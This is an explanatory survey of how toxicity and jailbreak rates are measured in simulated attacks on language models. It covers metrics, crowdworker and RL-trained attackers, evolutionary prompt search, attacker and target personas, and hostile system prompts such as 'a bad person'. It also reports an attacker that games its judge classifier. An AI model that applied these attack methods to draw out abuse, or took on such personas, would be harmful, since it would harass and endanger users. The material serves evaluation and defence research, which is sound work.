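# How Prompting Strategies Change the Rate of Toxic Outputs in Simulated Attacks, and How They Are Compared

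## What counts as a toxic output, and how is its rate measured?

Toxicity testing measures how often a language model, a program that writes text in reply to text, produces insults, hate, threats or other abuse. Developers test models before release, and academic researchers run tests to compare models or check whether a fix has worked. Abuse is rare in ordinary writing, so testers try to provoke it by posing as hostile users, or by having another program do so, and then count the abusive replies. This deliberate probing is called red teaming.

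A hostile user can ask for an insult outright, wrap the request in a story, give the model a nasty character to play, or build up to the request over many turns. Each of these is a prompting strategy, a repeatable way of phrasing, framing or sequencing messages, and the share of toxic replies can differ a great deal between them. The measured rate also depends on factors other than the strategy. A tester who draws 25 replies to every request will usually find more toxic output than one who draws a single reply, and a lenient judge will find less than a strict one. Separating the strategy's effect from these others takes some definitions and a little arithmetic.

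### Attacker, target model and judge

A simulated attack involves three roles. The attacker is the person or program that plays the hostile user, the target model is the model under test, and the judge is the person, classifier or model that decides whether a reply counts as toxic or harmful.

Suppose the base request, *q*, is to write an insulting message about a coworker. The attacker may send it unchanged or apply a strategy, such as asking for the message as dialogue in a play. Either way, the target model receives a prompt *p* = *A*(*q*) and returns a reply *r* = *M*(*p*), which might be abuse, a harmless joke or a refusal. The judge then reads the reply alongside the base request, rather than the prompt *p*, and returns a verdict *v* = *J*(*q*, *r*). *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) describes the same chain and notes that some judges return a yes or no,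 while others return a score between 0 and 1 that the tester converts to a yes or no using a threshold.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, define the target as a model together with its configuration: the system prompt (standing instructions that a deployer places before the conversation), the limit on reply length, and the temperature, which controls how much chance enters the choice of each word. The same model at a different temperature therefore counts as a different target. They also distinguish the judge from the criterion it stands in for, such as an expert's ruling on whether a reply breaks a company's policy. Testers want to know whether a reply meets the criterion, but they see only the judge's verdict, which is sometimes wrong.

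### Toxic language and harmful compliance

The most widely used definition of toxicity comes from Perspective API, a free scoring service that Google's Jigsaw unit built to help publishers moderate comments. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to make someone leave a discussion. Besides toxicity, its main attribute, the service scores severe toxicity, insults, profanity, threats, sexually explicit text and attacks on identity.

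Each score runs from 0 to 1. *aiXamine* (2025), a suite of safety tests, interprets a score of 0.7 to mean that seven in ten human moderators would call the text toxic. The score therefore reflects expected agreement among readers more than severity. A petty insult that everybody recognises can score higher than a veiled threat that half the readers miss. Most studies count a text as toxic if it scores 0.5 or higher.

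*"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) uses nearly the same definition outside the classifier, in an instruction that asks language models to rate comments from 0 to 100. But the definition was written for comments in a discussion, and a chatbot's reply to one person is somewhat different.

Studies of jailbreaks, meaning prompts built to get past a model's safeguards, usually count any reply in which the model did what it should have refused to do, whether or not the language is toxic. Mu points out that a reply can contain toxic language without fulfilling the request, and that a harmful answer can use entirely neutral language. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024), a Stanford collection of safety tests, covers violence, fraud, discrimination, sexual content, harassment and deception. One of its sample requests is for an email that persuades a named person to click a link. A good phishing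 email is courteous, so it contains nothing for a toxicity classifier to flag.

Harmful compliance and toxic output can overlap. Given a request from Kaiyom and colleagues' test for text harassing a gay or transgender person over their looks, DBRX, a 2024 model from Databricks, wrote a paragraph of personal abuse, which counts as both. But harassment is one of several categories in such collections of requests, so a model's overall score doesn't measure its toxic rate unless someone scores the requests for abusive text separately.

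### RealToxicityPrompts

Much of the vocabulary for toxic rates dates from 2020, when Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues released *RealToxicityPrompts*, a dataset of about 100,000 sentence beginnings. They scored sentences from a large corpus of English web pages that Reddit users had linked to, using Perspective API, and drew 25,000 from each of four equal score bands (0 to 0.25, and so on up to 1). They then cut each sentence in half, called the first half the prompt and the second half the continuation, and scored each half separately. About 22,000 prompts scored 0.5 or higher and count as toxic. To test a model, they gave it a prompt, let it write up to 20 tokens (words or pieces of words), and scored only the new text.

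The model is given the first half of a sentence from the web instead of a message from a hostile user. Because of how these prompts were built, the "non-toxic" ones are less innocuous than their name suggests. Half of the source sentences were chosen to score above 0.5 for toxicity, but only about a fifth of the prompts did. Many of the other prompts led up to abuse in the half of the sentence that the model never saw. In the underlying corpus, only 2.1% of documents reached 0.5. Results on the non-toxic prompts are therefore a poor guide to what a model does with an ordinary sentence.

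The targets were GPT-1, GPT-2, GPT-3 and two settings of the CTRL model. All were raw text predictors without the later training that teaches chat models to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The results are now mainly of historical interest, but researchers still use the two metrics.

### From scores to rates

Suppose a tester has *N* prompts and draws *k* replies to each, and let *s<sub>ij</sub>* be the toxicity score of reply *j* to prompt *i*. Expected maximum toxicity takes the worst reply to each prompt and averages those worst scores:

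$$\text{EMT}_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{j\le k}\, s_{ij}$$

Toxicity probability is the share of prompts with at least one toxic reply among the *k*:

$$\text{TP}_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[\max_{j\le k}\, s_{ij}\ge 0.5\right]$$

Suppose two prompts each get three replies, scoring 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 for the first prompt and 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3 for the second. The expected maximum toxicity is 0.5, the mean of each prompt's highest score (0.7 and 0.3). The toxicity probability is also 0.5, because one of the two prompts got a toxic reply. The toxic rate of replies is only one in six.

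Gehman and colleagues sampled *k* = 25 continuations per prompt. For GPT-3 they found a toxicity probability of 0.87 after toxic prompts and 0.50 after non-toxic ones, with expected maximum toxicities of 0.75 and 0.52. The 0.50 means that half of the non-toxic prompts led to at least one toxic continuation in 25 tries, so the share of all continuations that were toxic could still be small.

The arithmetic behind this is short. If every reply to a prompt has the same chance *p* of being toxic, independently of the others, then one reply is clean with probability 1 − *p* and all *k* are clean with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>. The chance of at least one toxic reply is what remains:

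$$P(\text{at least one in } k) = 1-(1-p)^k$$

If each reply has a 2% chance of being toxic (*p* = 0.02) and each prompt gets 25 replies (*k* = 25), the chance that a prompt gets at least one toxic reply is 1 − 0.98<sup>25</sup>, or about 40%. For the same model, that chance would be just under 10% with five replies and about 87% with a hundred.

Real prompts differ in difficulty, and the formula holds for each prompt separately, not for the average over a dataset. If one prompt in fifty always draws a toxic reply and the other forty-nine never do, the toxic rate of replies is again 2%, but the share of affected prompts is still only 2% after 25 tries per prompt. With the same average rate, that share can be anywhere from 2% to 40%, depending on how the risk is spread across prompts.

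In *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models*, Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar (2026) reran the smallest GPT-2 on part of the dataset, with one continuation per prompt and otherwise much the same settings as in 2020. About 4.2% of the continuations of non-toxic prompts scored above 0.5. Gehman and colleagues had reported 48% for the same model, but they counted prompts with at least one toxic continuation in 25. Most of that elevenfold gap comes from the change of metric. If every continuation had an independent 4.2% chance of being toxic, about 66% of prompts would produce at least one toxic continuation in 25, more than the 48% observed. Uneven risk across prompts would lower the observed figure, though the different selection of prompts and six years of changes to Perspective API may also have contributed.

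Jailbreak studies report an attack success rate instead. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, write it, for *n* base requests *q<sub>i</sub>* and up to *k* replies *y<sub>it</sub>* to each, as

$$\text{ASR}_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\left[\text{some } t\le k \text{ has } J(q_i,y_{it})=1\right]$$

This rate is calculated like toxicity probability, but it uses the judge's verdict instead of the 0.5 threshold. It again divides by the number of requests, not replies. It is the one-attempt rate when *k* = 1 and a single reply is sampled, and a best-of-*k* rate when there are more attempts.

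Nguyen and colleagues also show how much the attack success rate can differ between one reply per request and many, even without a prompting strategy. They sent 50 plainly worded harmful requests to Llama 2-7B-Chat, a small Meta model from 2023. With one reply per request, none of their three judges recorded a success. They then drew 100 replies per request at a common default temperature of 0.8. The attack success rate rose to 100% according to a judge that only checks for the absence of refusal phrases, 80% according to a trained classifier, and 50% according to a language model that scored how specific and convincing each answer was.

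A tiny risk per reply is enough to produce that last figure. If each of the 50 requests had about a 0.7% chance of success per reply, about half would succeed at least once in 100 replies, yet a single pass through all 50 would record no success about seven times in ten. The chances surely differed between requests, so 0.7% is an illustration, not an estimate of the model's failure rate. Even so, zero successes in 50 requests was weak evidence of safety.

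### What a rate needs beside it

Researchers still use RealToxicityPrompts in 2026, though mostly subsets of it and with altered procedures. In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026) ran 1,200 toxic prompts from the dataset on open models of up to 14 billion parameters. Under neutral system prompts, the average Perspective score was about 18% for ordinary instruction-following models and 42% for models further trained on worked reasoning. They also found no toxicity evaluation in the technical reports for Qwen3 and Claude Opus 4.6, which helps explain why so many published toxic rates concern small open models.

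Other papers use the same dataset but judge toxicity differently. *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?* (2026) uses 2,000 toxic prompts as input for a detoxification method and scores the continuations with a different classifier. *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (2026) uses that classifier too, but samples 100 replies to each of the first 1,000 prompts because it studies the small remaining risk from prompts that rarely produce toxic replies. *TriEval* (2026) uses a language model as the judge because Perspective API can change between versions. Perspective API will also shut down permanently after December 31, 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

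These choices are reasonable, but they produce numbers in different units that are reported under the same dataset's name. The denominator matters most. Stanford's older HELM leaderboard drew five replies per prompt at temperature 0.9, and Stanford AIMS's *RealToxicityPrompts* page warns that these results are not directly comparable with the 25-reply metrics.

A metric's name and description can be misleading. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu, 2026) reports a "toxicity probability" of 98.75% for Llama 3.1 8B on toxic prompts, which it describes as an average toxicity score, and an expected maximum toxicity of 0.84. An average score cannot exceed the average of the highest scores, so the description must contain an error. The 98.75% figure looks more like the share of prompts or replies above a toxicity threshold. If so, it isn't comparable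 with average toxicity scores from other papers.

The effect of temperature on the measured rate depends on the number of attempts. At a temperature of zero, a model returns essentially the same reply each time, so a hundred attempts reveal little more than one. Chouldechova and colleagues ran 100 harmful requests at a range of temperatures and found that the average one-attempt rate stayed mostly flat except at the highest settings, but the success chances of individual requests varied much more as the temperature rose. A tester who reports only the one-attempt average would see almost no effect of temperature, although an attacker who retries could benefit from a higher setting.

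A benchmark can keep its name while its attacks and judge change. HarmBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, originally combined its requests with 16 attack methods and used a purpose-built classifier as the judge. Stanford AIMS's *HarmBench* page explains that the version on Stanford's current safety leaderboard sends each request directly and uses a different judge. Both versions report a percentage, but only the original measures how well a model resists disguised requests.

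## How is an adversarial user simulated?

The rate of toxic outputs depends on where the hostile prompts came from. A tester can pay people to write them, have a language model generate hundreds of thousands of them, or run a search that keeps altering a prompt until the target model produces a toxic output. The methods differ mainly in how much each new prompt depends on what has already worked.

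Some notation helps here. Let *w*(*x*) be the share of an attacker's messages that consist of prompt *x*, and let *t*(*x*) be the chance that the target model answers *x* with a toxic output. The toxic rate of replies is then

$$\text{rate}=\sum_x w(x)\,t(x)$$

The target model and the judge determine *t*, while the attacker determines *w*. Two testers can therefore both correctly report very different rates for the same model because their attackers send different prompts.

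### Paid human attackers

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) collected 38,961 attacks on Anthropic models from 324 hired crowdworkers in the United States. Each attack was an open-ended conversation, usually of one to four turns, in which the worker tried to get an AI assistant to say "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things". The instructions asked workers to be creative, avoid obvious profanity and stick to one topic. After every turn, the worker saw two replies and picked the more harmful one, so there were two chances per turn to catch a bad reply. At the end, the worker rated the attack's success from 0 to 4.

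Twelve models played the assistant, covering three sizes (2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters) and four safety treatments. The plain model had only one sample conversation in its prompt, to make it behave like an assistant. The prompted model had fourteen, all showing helpful, honest and harmless behaviour. With rejection sampling, the system generated 16 replies and showed the worker the two that a separate scoring model ranked least harmful. The fourth treatment, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trained the model to write replies that the scoring model rated highly. The researchers assigned workers to models at random and did not tell them which model they were attacking, so differences between the models' results are unlikely to come from differences between the workers.

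The protective prompt made the model no harder to attack. This surprised the researchers, who had found that the same prompt reduced toxicity on fixed tests, especially in the largest model. They suggest that the sentence openings in RealToxicityPrompts are less adversarial than a person in conversation. If that is right, a safeguard can lower the rate of toxic outputs on a fixed list of prompts but do little against people who adapt. Rejection sampling resisted attacks best at every model size, although the researchers thought this was partly because it led to evasive answers.

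When a scoring model rated the worst reply in each conversation, larger models trained with human feedback were harder to attack. But the researchers had trained these models to get high scores from that same scoring model, and the workers' own ratings showed no clear trend with size, so the result is weaker evidence about human attackers than it first appears.

Workers considered about 35% of their attacks successful. This figure is not the rate of toxic outputs, because it covers many kinds of harm, each conversation gave the attacker several chances, and the attackers judged their own success. Attempts to draw out offensive language seemed to work less often than requests for advice on violence, so the figure may overstate how often attacks produced abuse. When reviewers re-rated 1,000 of the conversations, they and the original attackers often disagreed. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss's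 kappa (where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.32 on the five-point scale and 0.49 after the researchers reduced the ratings to yes or no.

About 50 people wrote about 80% of the attacks, so *w* in the notation above mostly describes their habits, and some were much better at the task than others. Pay also affected what workers wrote. Most earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for five conversations, and some worked faster by reusing a template that asked for an insulting name for one target after another. Adjusting for the most prolific workers and for differences in skill did not change the main comparisons between models, so those comparisons are more reliable than the absolute success rate.

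A crowd of this size can also miss some types of attack. In informal tests, Ganguli and colleagues found that the model trained with human feedback produced offensive text when asked to play a malevolent character. They report that this type of attack was absent from the released dataset.

### Questions written by a language model

In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) used a language model instead of crowd workers to simulate adversarial users. Their target was a chatbot built on Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter DeepMind model from 2021. Gopher also wrote the questions, and a smaller version of it, trained on human-labelled hostile chats, classified each reply as offensive or not. The researchers tried four ways of generating questions, each making more use of these classifications than the one before.

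In zero-shot generation, the attacker sees no example questions. The researchers gave it the start of a numbered list of questions to ask someone and let it continue. They sampled repeatedly until they had half a million distinct questions. The chatbot gave an offensive reply to 18,444 of them, or 3.7%.

Stochastic few-shot generation puts five of those questions into the list as examples before the attacker writes a new one. The program picks the examples at random but favours questions that drew offensive replies. A question's chance of being picked is proportional to *e*<sup>*r*/*T*</sup>, where *r* is the judge's probability that the reply was offensive and *T* is 0.1. A question with *r* = 0.9 is about 3,000 times as likely to be picked as one with *r* = 0.1. The examples change with every draw, which keeps the new questions varied. This method drew more offensive replies than zero-shot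 generation at about the same diversity.

For supervised learning, the researchers trained the attacker on the zero-shot questions that had worked, making only one pass over the data so that it would not memorise them. The resulting questions succeeded about as often as the few-shot ones but were less diverse.

Reinforcement learning closes the loop. The attacker writes a question, the chatbot replies, and the judge's score becomes a reward that makes similar questions more likely in future. The reward was −log(1 − *r*), which rises from about 0.7 when *r* is 0.5 to 4.6 when *r* is 0.99, so near-certain successes count for far more than borderline ones. Left alone, such training tends to settle on one question. The researchers therefore added a penalty for drifting away from the supervised attacker they had started with:

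$$L=\alpha\,L_{\text{drift}}+(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{reward}}$$

A larger *α* keeps the attacker closer to its starting point. At *α* = 0.4, its questions were about as diverse, and about as difficult for the chatbot, as those written by paid human attackers for an earlier dataset. At *α* = 0.3, more than 40% of the chatbot's replies were offensive, but 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible", usually in some version of the question of what the chatbot would do if nobody could see it.

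The 3.7% and 40% rates came from the same target model and judge, and only *w* differed. The 40% rate mostly reflects how often the chatbot fails on one hypothetical, so a developer might lower it substantially by fixing that one weakness.

The human attackers also wrote offensive questions more often, about 36% of the time, compared with 2.3% for zero-shot generation and at most 19% for reinforcement learning. Perez and colleagues conclude that people and programs find different failures and that testers should use both.

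### The trade between success and diversity

The attacker collapses onto one word because it maximises only the toxic rate, which is a weighted average of the values *t*(*x*). A weighted average is highest when all the weight is on the largest value, so the attacker does best by sending only the prompt with the highest *t*(*x*).

In *Stable-GFlowNet*, Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026) avoid this by training the attacker to send each prompt in proportion to its reward. Suppose three prompts succeed 90%, 80% and 10% of the time. An attacker that maximises success sends only the first and succeeds 90% of the time. A proportional attacker sends them 50%, 44% and 6% of the time. It succeeds less often, about 81% of the time, but also reveals the second weakness.

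Training towards exact proportions is difficult because it seems to require the total reward over every possible prompt. Kwon and colleagues get around this by comparing prompts two at a time, since the total cancels out of a ratio:

$$\frac{w(x_1)}{w(x_2)}=\frac{R(x_1)}{R(x_2)}$$

where *R* is the reward. Their attacker found 134 distinct attacks, against 17 for an earlier method with the same goal, and 92% of its attacks succeeded. They also had to stop it from writing nonsense. Toxicity classifiers often give gibberish a score of 0.2 or 0.3, which is enough to lead an attacker astray, so prompts containing very improbable words earned no reward.

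Success is simple to score once there is a judge, but diversity has no agreed measure. Many studies use Self-BLEU, which compares the words and short phrases in each prompt with those in the attacker's other prompts. It runs from 0 to 1, with higher values meaning more repetition. Self-BLEU measures only wording, so two paraphrases of one idea can count as diverse. Other studies convert each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and average the distances between embeddings. Kwon and colleagues count distinct successful attacks, which is easier to interpret, but the total depends on how different two attacks must be to be counted separately and on how many attacks the tester generates.

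*Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) compared several attackers against OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. Each attacker made ten attempts at each of 654 goals. An attempt succeeded if OpenAI's moderation classifier scored the reply at 0.5 or more in any category of unsafe content. The paper measured diversity as the average distance between the attacks' embeddings.

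| Attacker | Average success | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| One example in the prompt, no training | 0.01 | 0.24 |
| Reinforcement learning for success alone | 0.96 | 0.02 |
| The same, with a reward for novelty | 0.69 | 0.08 |
| Reinforcement learning with a separate goal for each attack | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| The same, with a reward for differing from its own earlier attempts | 0.86 | 0.15 |

The untrained attacker was the most varied and almost never succeeded, while the attacker trained for success alone was nearly the reverse. The last two rows show that the trade-off between success and diversity can improve considerably. The figures also vary between training runs, most of all for the novelty reward, where the success rate had a spread of 0.42 across three runs.

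A tester who needs only one success in ten attempts may not have to trade success for variety. When Beutel and colleagues counted only the most effective of the ten attempts at each goal, the attackers in the second and last rows both reached 100%, although the varied attacker had a lower average success rate.

The 0.96 is based on a moderation classifier that flagged unsafe content of any kind, whether or not it matched the assigned goal. When the researchers measured whether the reply did what the goal called for, the attacker trained for success alone scored 0. It had found something the classifier would flag and elicited it repeatedly, whatever the goal. The attacker in the last row scored only 0.03 on this test. Beutel and colleagues warn that an automated attacker may exploit weaknesses in the judge rather than in the target model.

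In a newer experiment, variety fell only late in training. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, trained a 14-billion-parameter attacker against a small chat model that also learned to refuse successful attacks. Tava measured variety as the average distance between the attacker's attacks on each request, divided by the same distance before training. After 12 rounds of training, each with two updates to the attacker, this ratio was between 0.61 and 0.63 in all three runs, and the one-attempt rate against the original, untrained defender had risen by 58 to 81 percentage points. But the ratio had first risen in two of the runs, to 1.41 and 1.66, and it did not fall below 0.75 and stay there until the last few rounds. The test covered just 26 harmful requests, and Tava decided when to stop after seeing interim results, so the exact timing deserves little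 weight.

More successful attackers are not always less diverse. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), an untrained attacker's successful prompts were only slightly more diverse than those of the best trained attackers, and among the trained attackers, the more successful ones also tended to be more diverse. But diversity alone does little to make attacks succeed. Among the existing attackers that *CoFiBreak* (2026) compared, the most diverse had a best-of-10 rate of only 11.0% against Claude Opus 4.6.

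Casper, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Explore, Establish, Exploit*, found a case in which an attack's success depended on the variety of its prompts. Their target was GPT-2-xl, a 1.5-billion-parameter text predictor from 2019. They sampled 80,000 sentences from it without a prompt, and a toxicity classifier, used in place of human raters, labeled fewer than 1% toxic. The team trained new classifiers on these labels and used reinforcement learning to train a smaller GPT-2 model to write prompts. The reward combined the new classifiers' confidence that a continuation was toxic with the average distance between prompts in the same batch.

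With both parts of the reward, 31% of the continuations were toxic, averaged over two runs. Without the reward for distance, the attacker collapsed into repeating "would" and "you", and none of the continuations were toxic.

The rise from under 1% to 31% combines the effect of optimisation with whatever effect an ordinary hostile prompt would have had, because the lower figure is for text that the model wrote without any prompt. The classifier also labelled a sentence as toxic from a probability of 0.1, far below the usual threshold of 0.5.

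### Searching for the most toxic reply

Evolutionary search improves one prompt at a time, without training an attacker that can keep writing new prompts, as reinforcement learning does. *How Toxic Can You Get?* (Corbo, Bancale and colleagues, 2025) presents an evolutionary search tool called EvoTox. It starts from a question in a public collection of harmful questions and asks a second language model for five rewrites, aimed at homophobic, insulting, racist, sexist and generally toxic replies. The target model answers each rewrite, Perspective API scores each answer in six categories, and EvoTox uses the highest of the six scores. The rewrite with the most toxic answer becomes the new starting point if that answer scores at least as high as the answer to the current question. Ten generations take 50 tests.

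The targets were Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B and Vicuna 13B, all from 2023 or 2024. Corbo and colleagues repeated each EvoTox search 100 times and compared the best score from each run with the best from 50 randomly chosen questions. The EvoTox score was almost always higher. It also beat the score from a set of well-known jailbreak templates between 85% and 99% of the time, depending on the models and the version of EvoTox, although the templates sometimes reached higher maximum scores. Giving the rewriting model a record of its earlier attempts made the search worse, possibly because the longer instructions were harder for it to follow. The search improved when the rewriting model had no safety training.

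These results describe the best score in 50 tests, so they are not rates of toxic output. The scores were also not especially high. In preliminary runs, the average levelled off at about 0.35, below the usual threshold for toxicity. Human raters judged the replies more harshly. Thirty psychologists and psychotherapists rated a sample of replies from 1 (not toxic) to 5 (extremely toxic), giving an average of 1.6 to replies to the original questions and 4.5 to replies to the evolved ones.

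Part of that difference arises because the search can change the request itself as well as its phrasing. Many of the original questions, such as one about using number theory to get past a firewall, have nothing to do with abuse. In an example from the paper, several rewrites turn a question about manipulating historical statistics into one about spreading hatred of a minority. The gain over the original questions is therefore larger than the effect of rewording alone.

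*ToxiPrompt* (Lee and Lee, 2026) also trains an attacker, but in two stages. The first stage rewards the attacker only for prompts that differ from one another in wording and meaning, and a paraphrasing model adds more variants. The second stage rewards it for drawing toxic replies, while a penalty that shrinks over time keeps it close to what it learned in the first. The training starts from the human attacks released by Ganguli and colleagues, using only those that had drawn harmful replies.

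To rank attackers, Lee and Lee combine diversity *d* (1 minus Self-BLEU) and toxicity *τ* in a harmonic mean:

$$H=\frac{2d\tau}{d+\tau}$$

This average is low whenever either part is low, so an attacker that endlessly repeats itself scores poorly even if its results are very toxic. Against Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, ToxiPrompt had a diversity of 0.97 and a toxicity of 0.651, for a combined score of 0.779. The best of four earlier attackers had 0.768 and 0.610, for a combined score of 0.680. Most of the improvement comes from diversity, since ToxiPrompt's combined score would have been about 0.70 with the earlier attacker's diversity.

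For each prompt, Lee and Lee sampled several replies and kept the highest Perspective score, much as expected maximum toxicity does, so the toxicity of 0.651 is not the share of replies that were toxic. The method also generates several candidate prompts at test time and selects the one with the worst reply, as long as it is novel enough. When they used the mean score instead of the maximum during training, the attacker elicited less toxicity. Without retraining, the attacker did about equally well against other Llama models of up to 8 billion parameters and somewhat worse against Qwen and Mistral models. These results are weak evidence about large commercial models in 2026.

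### Attacker personas

Another way to vary the prompts is to change who appears to be writing them. *Persona Teaming* (Deng, Kim and colleagues, 2025) gave the attacking model a character description and asked it to rewrite each request as that person would. Some personas were experts in manipulation, such as a political strategist or a "historical revisionist", and others were ordinary users, such as a stay-at-home mother or a yoga instructor. In another version, the attacking model invented a new persona to suit each request and kept it if a judge rated it at least as suitable as the current one.

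They added these personas to RainbowPlus, a program that rewrites harmful requests across a grid of risk categories and attack styles. GPT-4o served as attacker, target and judge. *PersonaTeaming* (Deng, Jha and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison on six targets: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, two sizes of Qwen2.5, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro. Success is the share of rewritten prompts that drew an unsafe reply, and diversity is 1 minus Self-BLEU.

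| Attacker persona | Success, GPT-4o | Diversity, GPT-4o | Success, six-model mean | Diversity, six-model mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.11 | 0.61 | 0.15 | 0.59 |
| Political strategist | 0.18 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.55 |
| Historical revisionist | 0.28 | 0.51 | 0.26 | 0.58 |
| Stay-at-home mother | 0.13 | 0.60 | 0.14 | 0.57 |
| Yoga instructor | 0.13 | 0.54 | 0.13 | 0.63 |
| Newly invented experts | 0.23 | 0.62 | 0.22 | 0.63 |
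| Newly invented ordinary users | 0.15 | 0.67 | 0.16 | 0.67 |

Expert personas raised success in both studies. A single fixed expert also made the prompts more alike, since every rewrite drew on the same background. Inventing a new expert for each request gave the best balance, raising success about 46% above the baseline across the six models and slightly increasing diversity.

The evidence for ordinary personas is much weaker. On GPT-4o, the two fixed personas raised the success rate from 0.11 to 0.13. With about 2,000 prompts per condition, that difference would be of borderline statistical significance even if all the prompts were independent, and prompts derived from the same requests are not independent. Across six models, both personas had success rates slightly below the baseline.

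It is also unclear how much of the experts' effect comes from the persona itself. The historical revisionist worked by setting requests in earlier eras, which was already one of RainbowPlus's attack styles, so the persona may only have made the attacker use an effective framing more often. The requests came from HarmBench and cover many kinds of harm, so the results do not show how much a persona changes the rate of abusive language in particular.

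Deng and colleagues state that their method is not meant to reproduce how real people with these backgrounds would attack. The 2026 study also asked 11 practitioners who test AI systems for a living to write personas. Those who wrote as themselves were more reluctant to push towards harmful content than those who invented a character. One explained that "Writing 'I' felt too close". If paid attackers hold back in the same way, human red teaming will understate what a determined abuser would try.

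### Which hostile user each method estimates

The zero-shot questions best simulate a user with no hostile plan. Perez and colleagues prompted Gopher only for questions to ask someone, so the 3.7% rate of offensive replies estimates how often the Gopher chatbot would offend a person making conversation, to the extent that Gopher's questions resemble people's. The crowdworkers better represent a typical hostile user, who is an amateur with a few minutes to spend and no special knowledge of the model. However, their average depends heavily on fifty prolific paid workers.

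A skilled attacker has several approaches that often work. The most effective crowdworkers fit this description, as do attackers trained for both success and variety. Invented expert personas fit it more loosely. The success rates of all three estimate the success rate per attempt that someone who had studied the target model could achieve.

EvoTox and ToxiPrompt look for the worst prompt, and reinforcement learning with a weak penalty does much the same. Their results show how badly the target model can behave, but not how often anyone would send such a prompt. They are only lower bounds, because a search may miss a worse prompt. A low result can therefore mean that the target model is robust or that the search was poor. With GPT-2-xl as the target, Casper and colleagues measured a toxic rate of 0% with the attacker that had collapsed and 31% with the one that had not.

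## How much do assigned roles and system prompts change the toxic rate?

The attackers in the previous section could change only the user's messages. Many toxicity tests instead change the system prompt, telling the target model to insult people, play a cruel character or avoid offensive language. Hostile and protective system prompts both depend on the model's training to follow instructions, so a model that follows system prompts closely may be easy to make either safer or abusive.

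### Who can write a system prompt?

With an ordinary chatbot, the company that runs the service writes the system prompt and users cannot edit it. Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, likewise assume that their main attacker controls the user's messages and outside material that the system reads, but not the system prompt. But developers who build products through a model's programming interface write the system prompt themselves, as does anyone who runs a downloadable model on their own hardware.

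A test with a hostile system prompt therefore represents the person who sets up the model. That person might want to produce hateful posts in bulk, or might work for a games company that casts the model as a villain without expecting it to abuse players unprompted. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *DECODINGTRUST*, also consider an intruder who takes control of the prompts. The test is much less informative about a chatbot user who can only type messages. That user can still ask the model to play a character, but the model may respond differently than it would if the same words were in a system prompt.

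### Target personas

A target persona is a character that the tester tells the target model to play. An attacker persona instead changes who seems to be asking.

In *Toxicity in CHATGPT*, Deshpande, Murahari and colleagues (2023) assigned 90 personas to gpt-3.5-turbo, a ChatGPT model, in March 2023. Sixty-nine were historical figures such as politicians, journalists and athletes. Twelve were common names from six countries, and nine were bare descriptions such as "a good person" or "a bad person". The system prompt told the model to copy the persona's style and word choice.

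The researchers gave the model two tasks. In the first, they asked it to say something, usually negative, about more than 120 subjects, including countries, religions, professions and sexual orientations. They sampled five replies for each combination of persona and subject. In the second, the model completed 2,000 sentence openings from RealToxicityPrompts, once per persona. The two tasks produced about half a million replies.

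Perspective API scored the replies for toxicity. For the statements about subjects, the researchers kept the highest of the five scores and averaged these maxima. They also reported the probability of responding, which is how often the model did not refuse a request for something toxic. A program identified refusals by stock phrases, such as an apology at the start, and the researchers checked it by hand on 200 replies.

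| Target persona | Toxicity of statements (highest of five) | Probability of responding | Toxicity of sentence completions (one reply) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| A good person | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| A normal person | 0.14 | 0.38 | 0.11 |
| A bad person | 0.62 | 0.96 | 0.42 |
| A nasty person | 0.63 | 0.92 | 0.53 |
| Dictators, average | 0.40 | 0.86 | 0.16 |
| Journalists, average | 0.29 | 0.70 | 0.15 |
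| Businesspeople, average | 0.15 | 0.52 | 0.11 |

The first two measures need to be read together because the toxicity score covers only the replies in which the model answered. If *a* is the probability of responding and *s* is the average score of an answer, and refusals score close to zero, then

$$\text{average score over all replies}\approx a\,s$$

Without a persona, the product is 0.13 × 0.11, or about 0.014. For "a bad person" it is 0.96 × 0.62, or about 0.60. The toxicity score alone rose less than sixfold, but the product rose about fortyfold, which shows how much a comparison can miss if it leaves out refusals. The product is only an illustration, because the scores are maxima and the two measures come from partly different requests.

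The probability of responding can also be misleading on its own. With the persona "a normal person", the model was about three times as likely to respond as with no persona, but its answers were hardly more toxic. Assigning even a harmless role seems to have made the model refuse less often.

Some of the rise from 0.11 to 0.62 may also come from taking the highest of five scores, because more of the replies were answers. If each reply has an independent 13% chance of being an answer, five tries that produce at least one answer produce 1.3 on average. At 96%, they produce 4.8. The highest of nearly five scores tends to exceed the highest of one or two, even if the answers themselves are equally toxic. The sentence completions avoid this problem because each got a single reply, and "a bad person" still raised their average score from 0.09 to 0.42, so the persona clearly had a large effect of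 its own.

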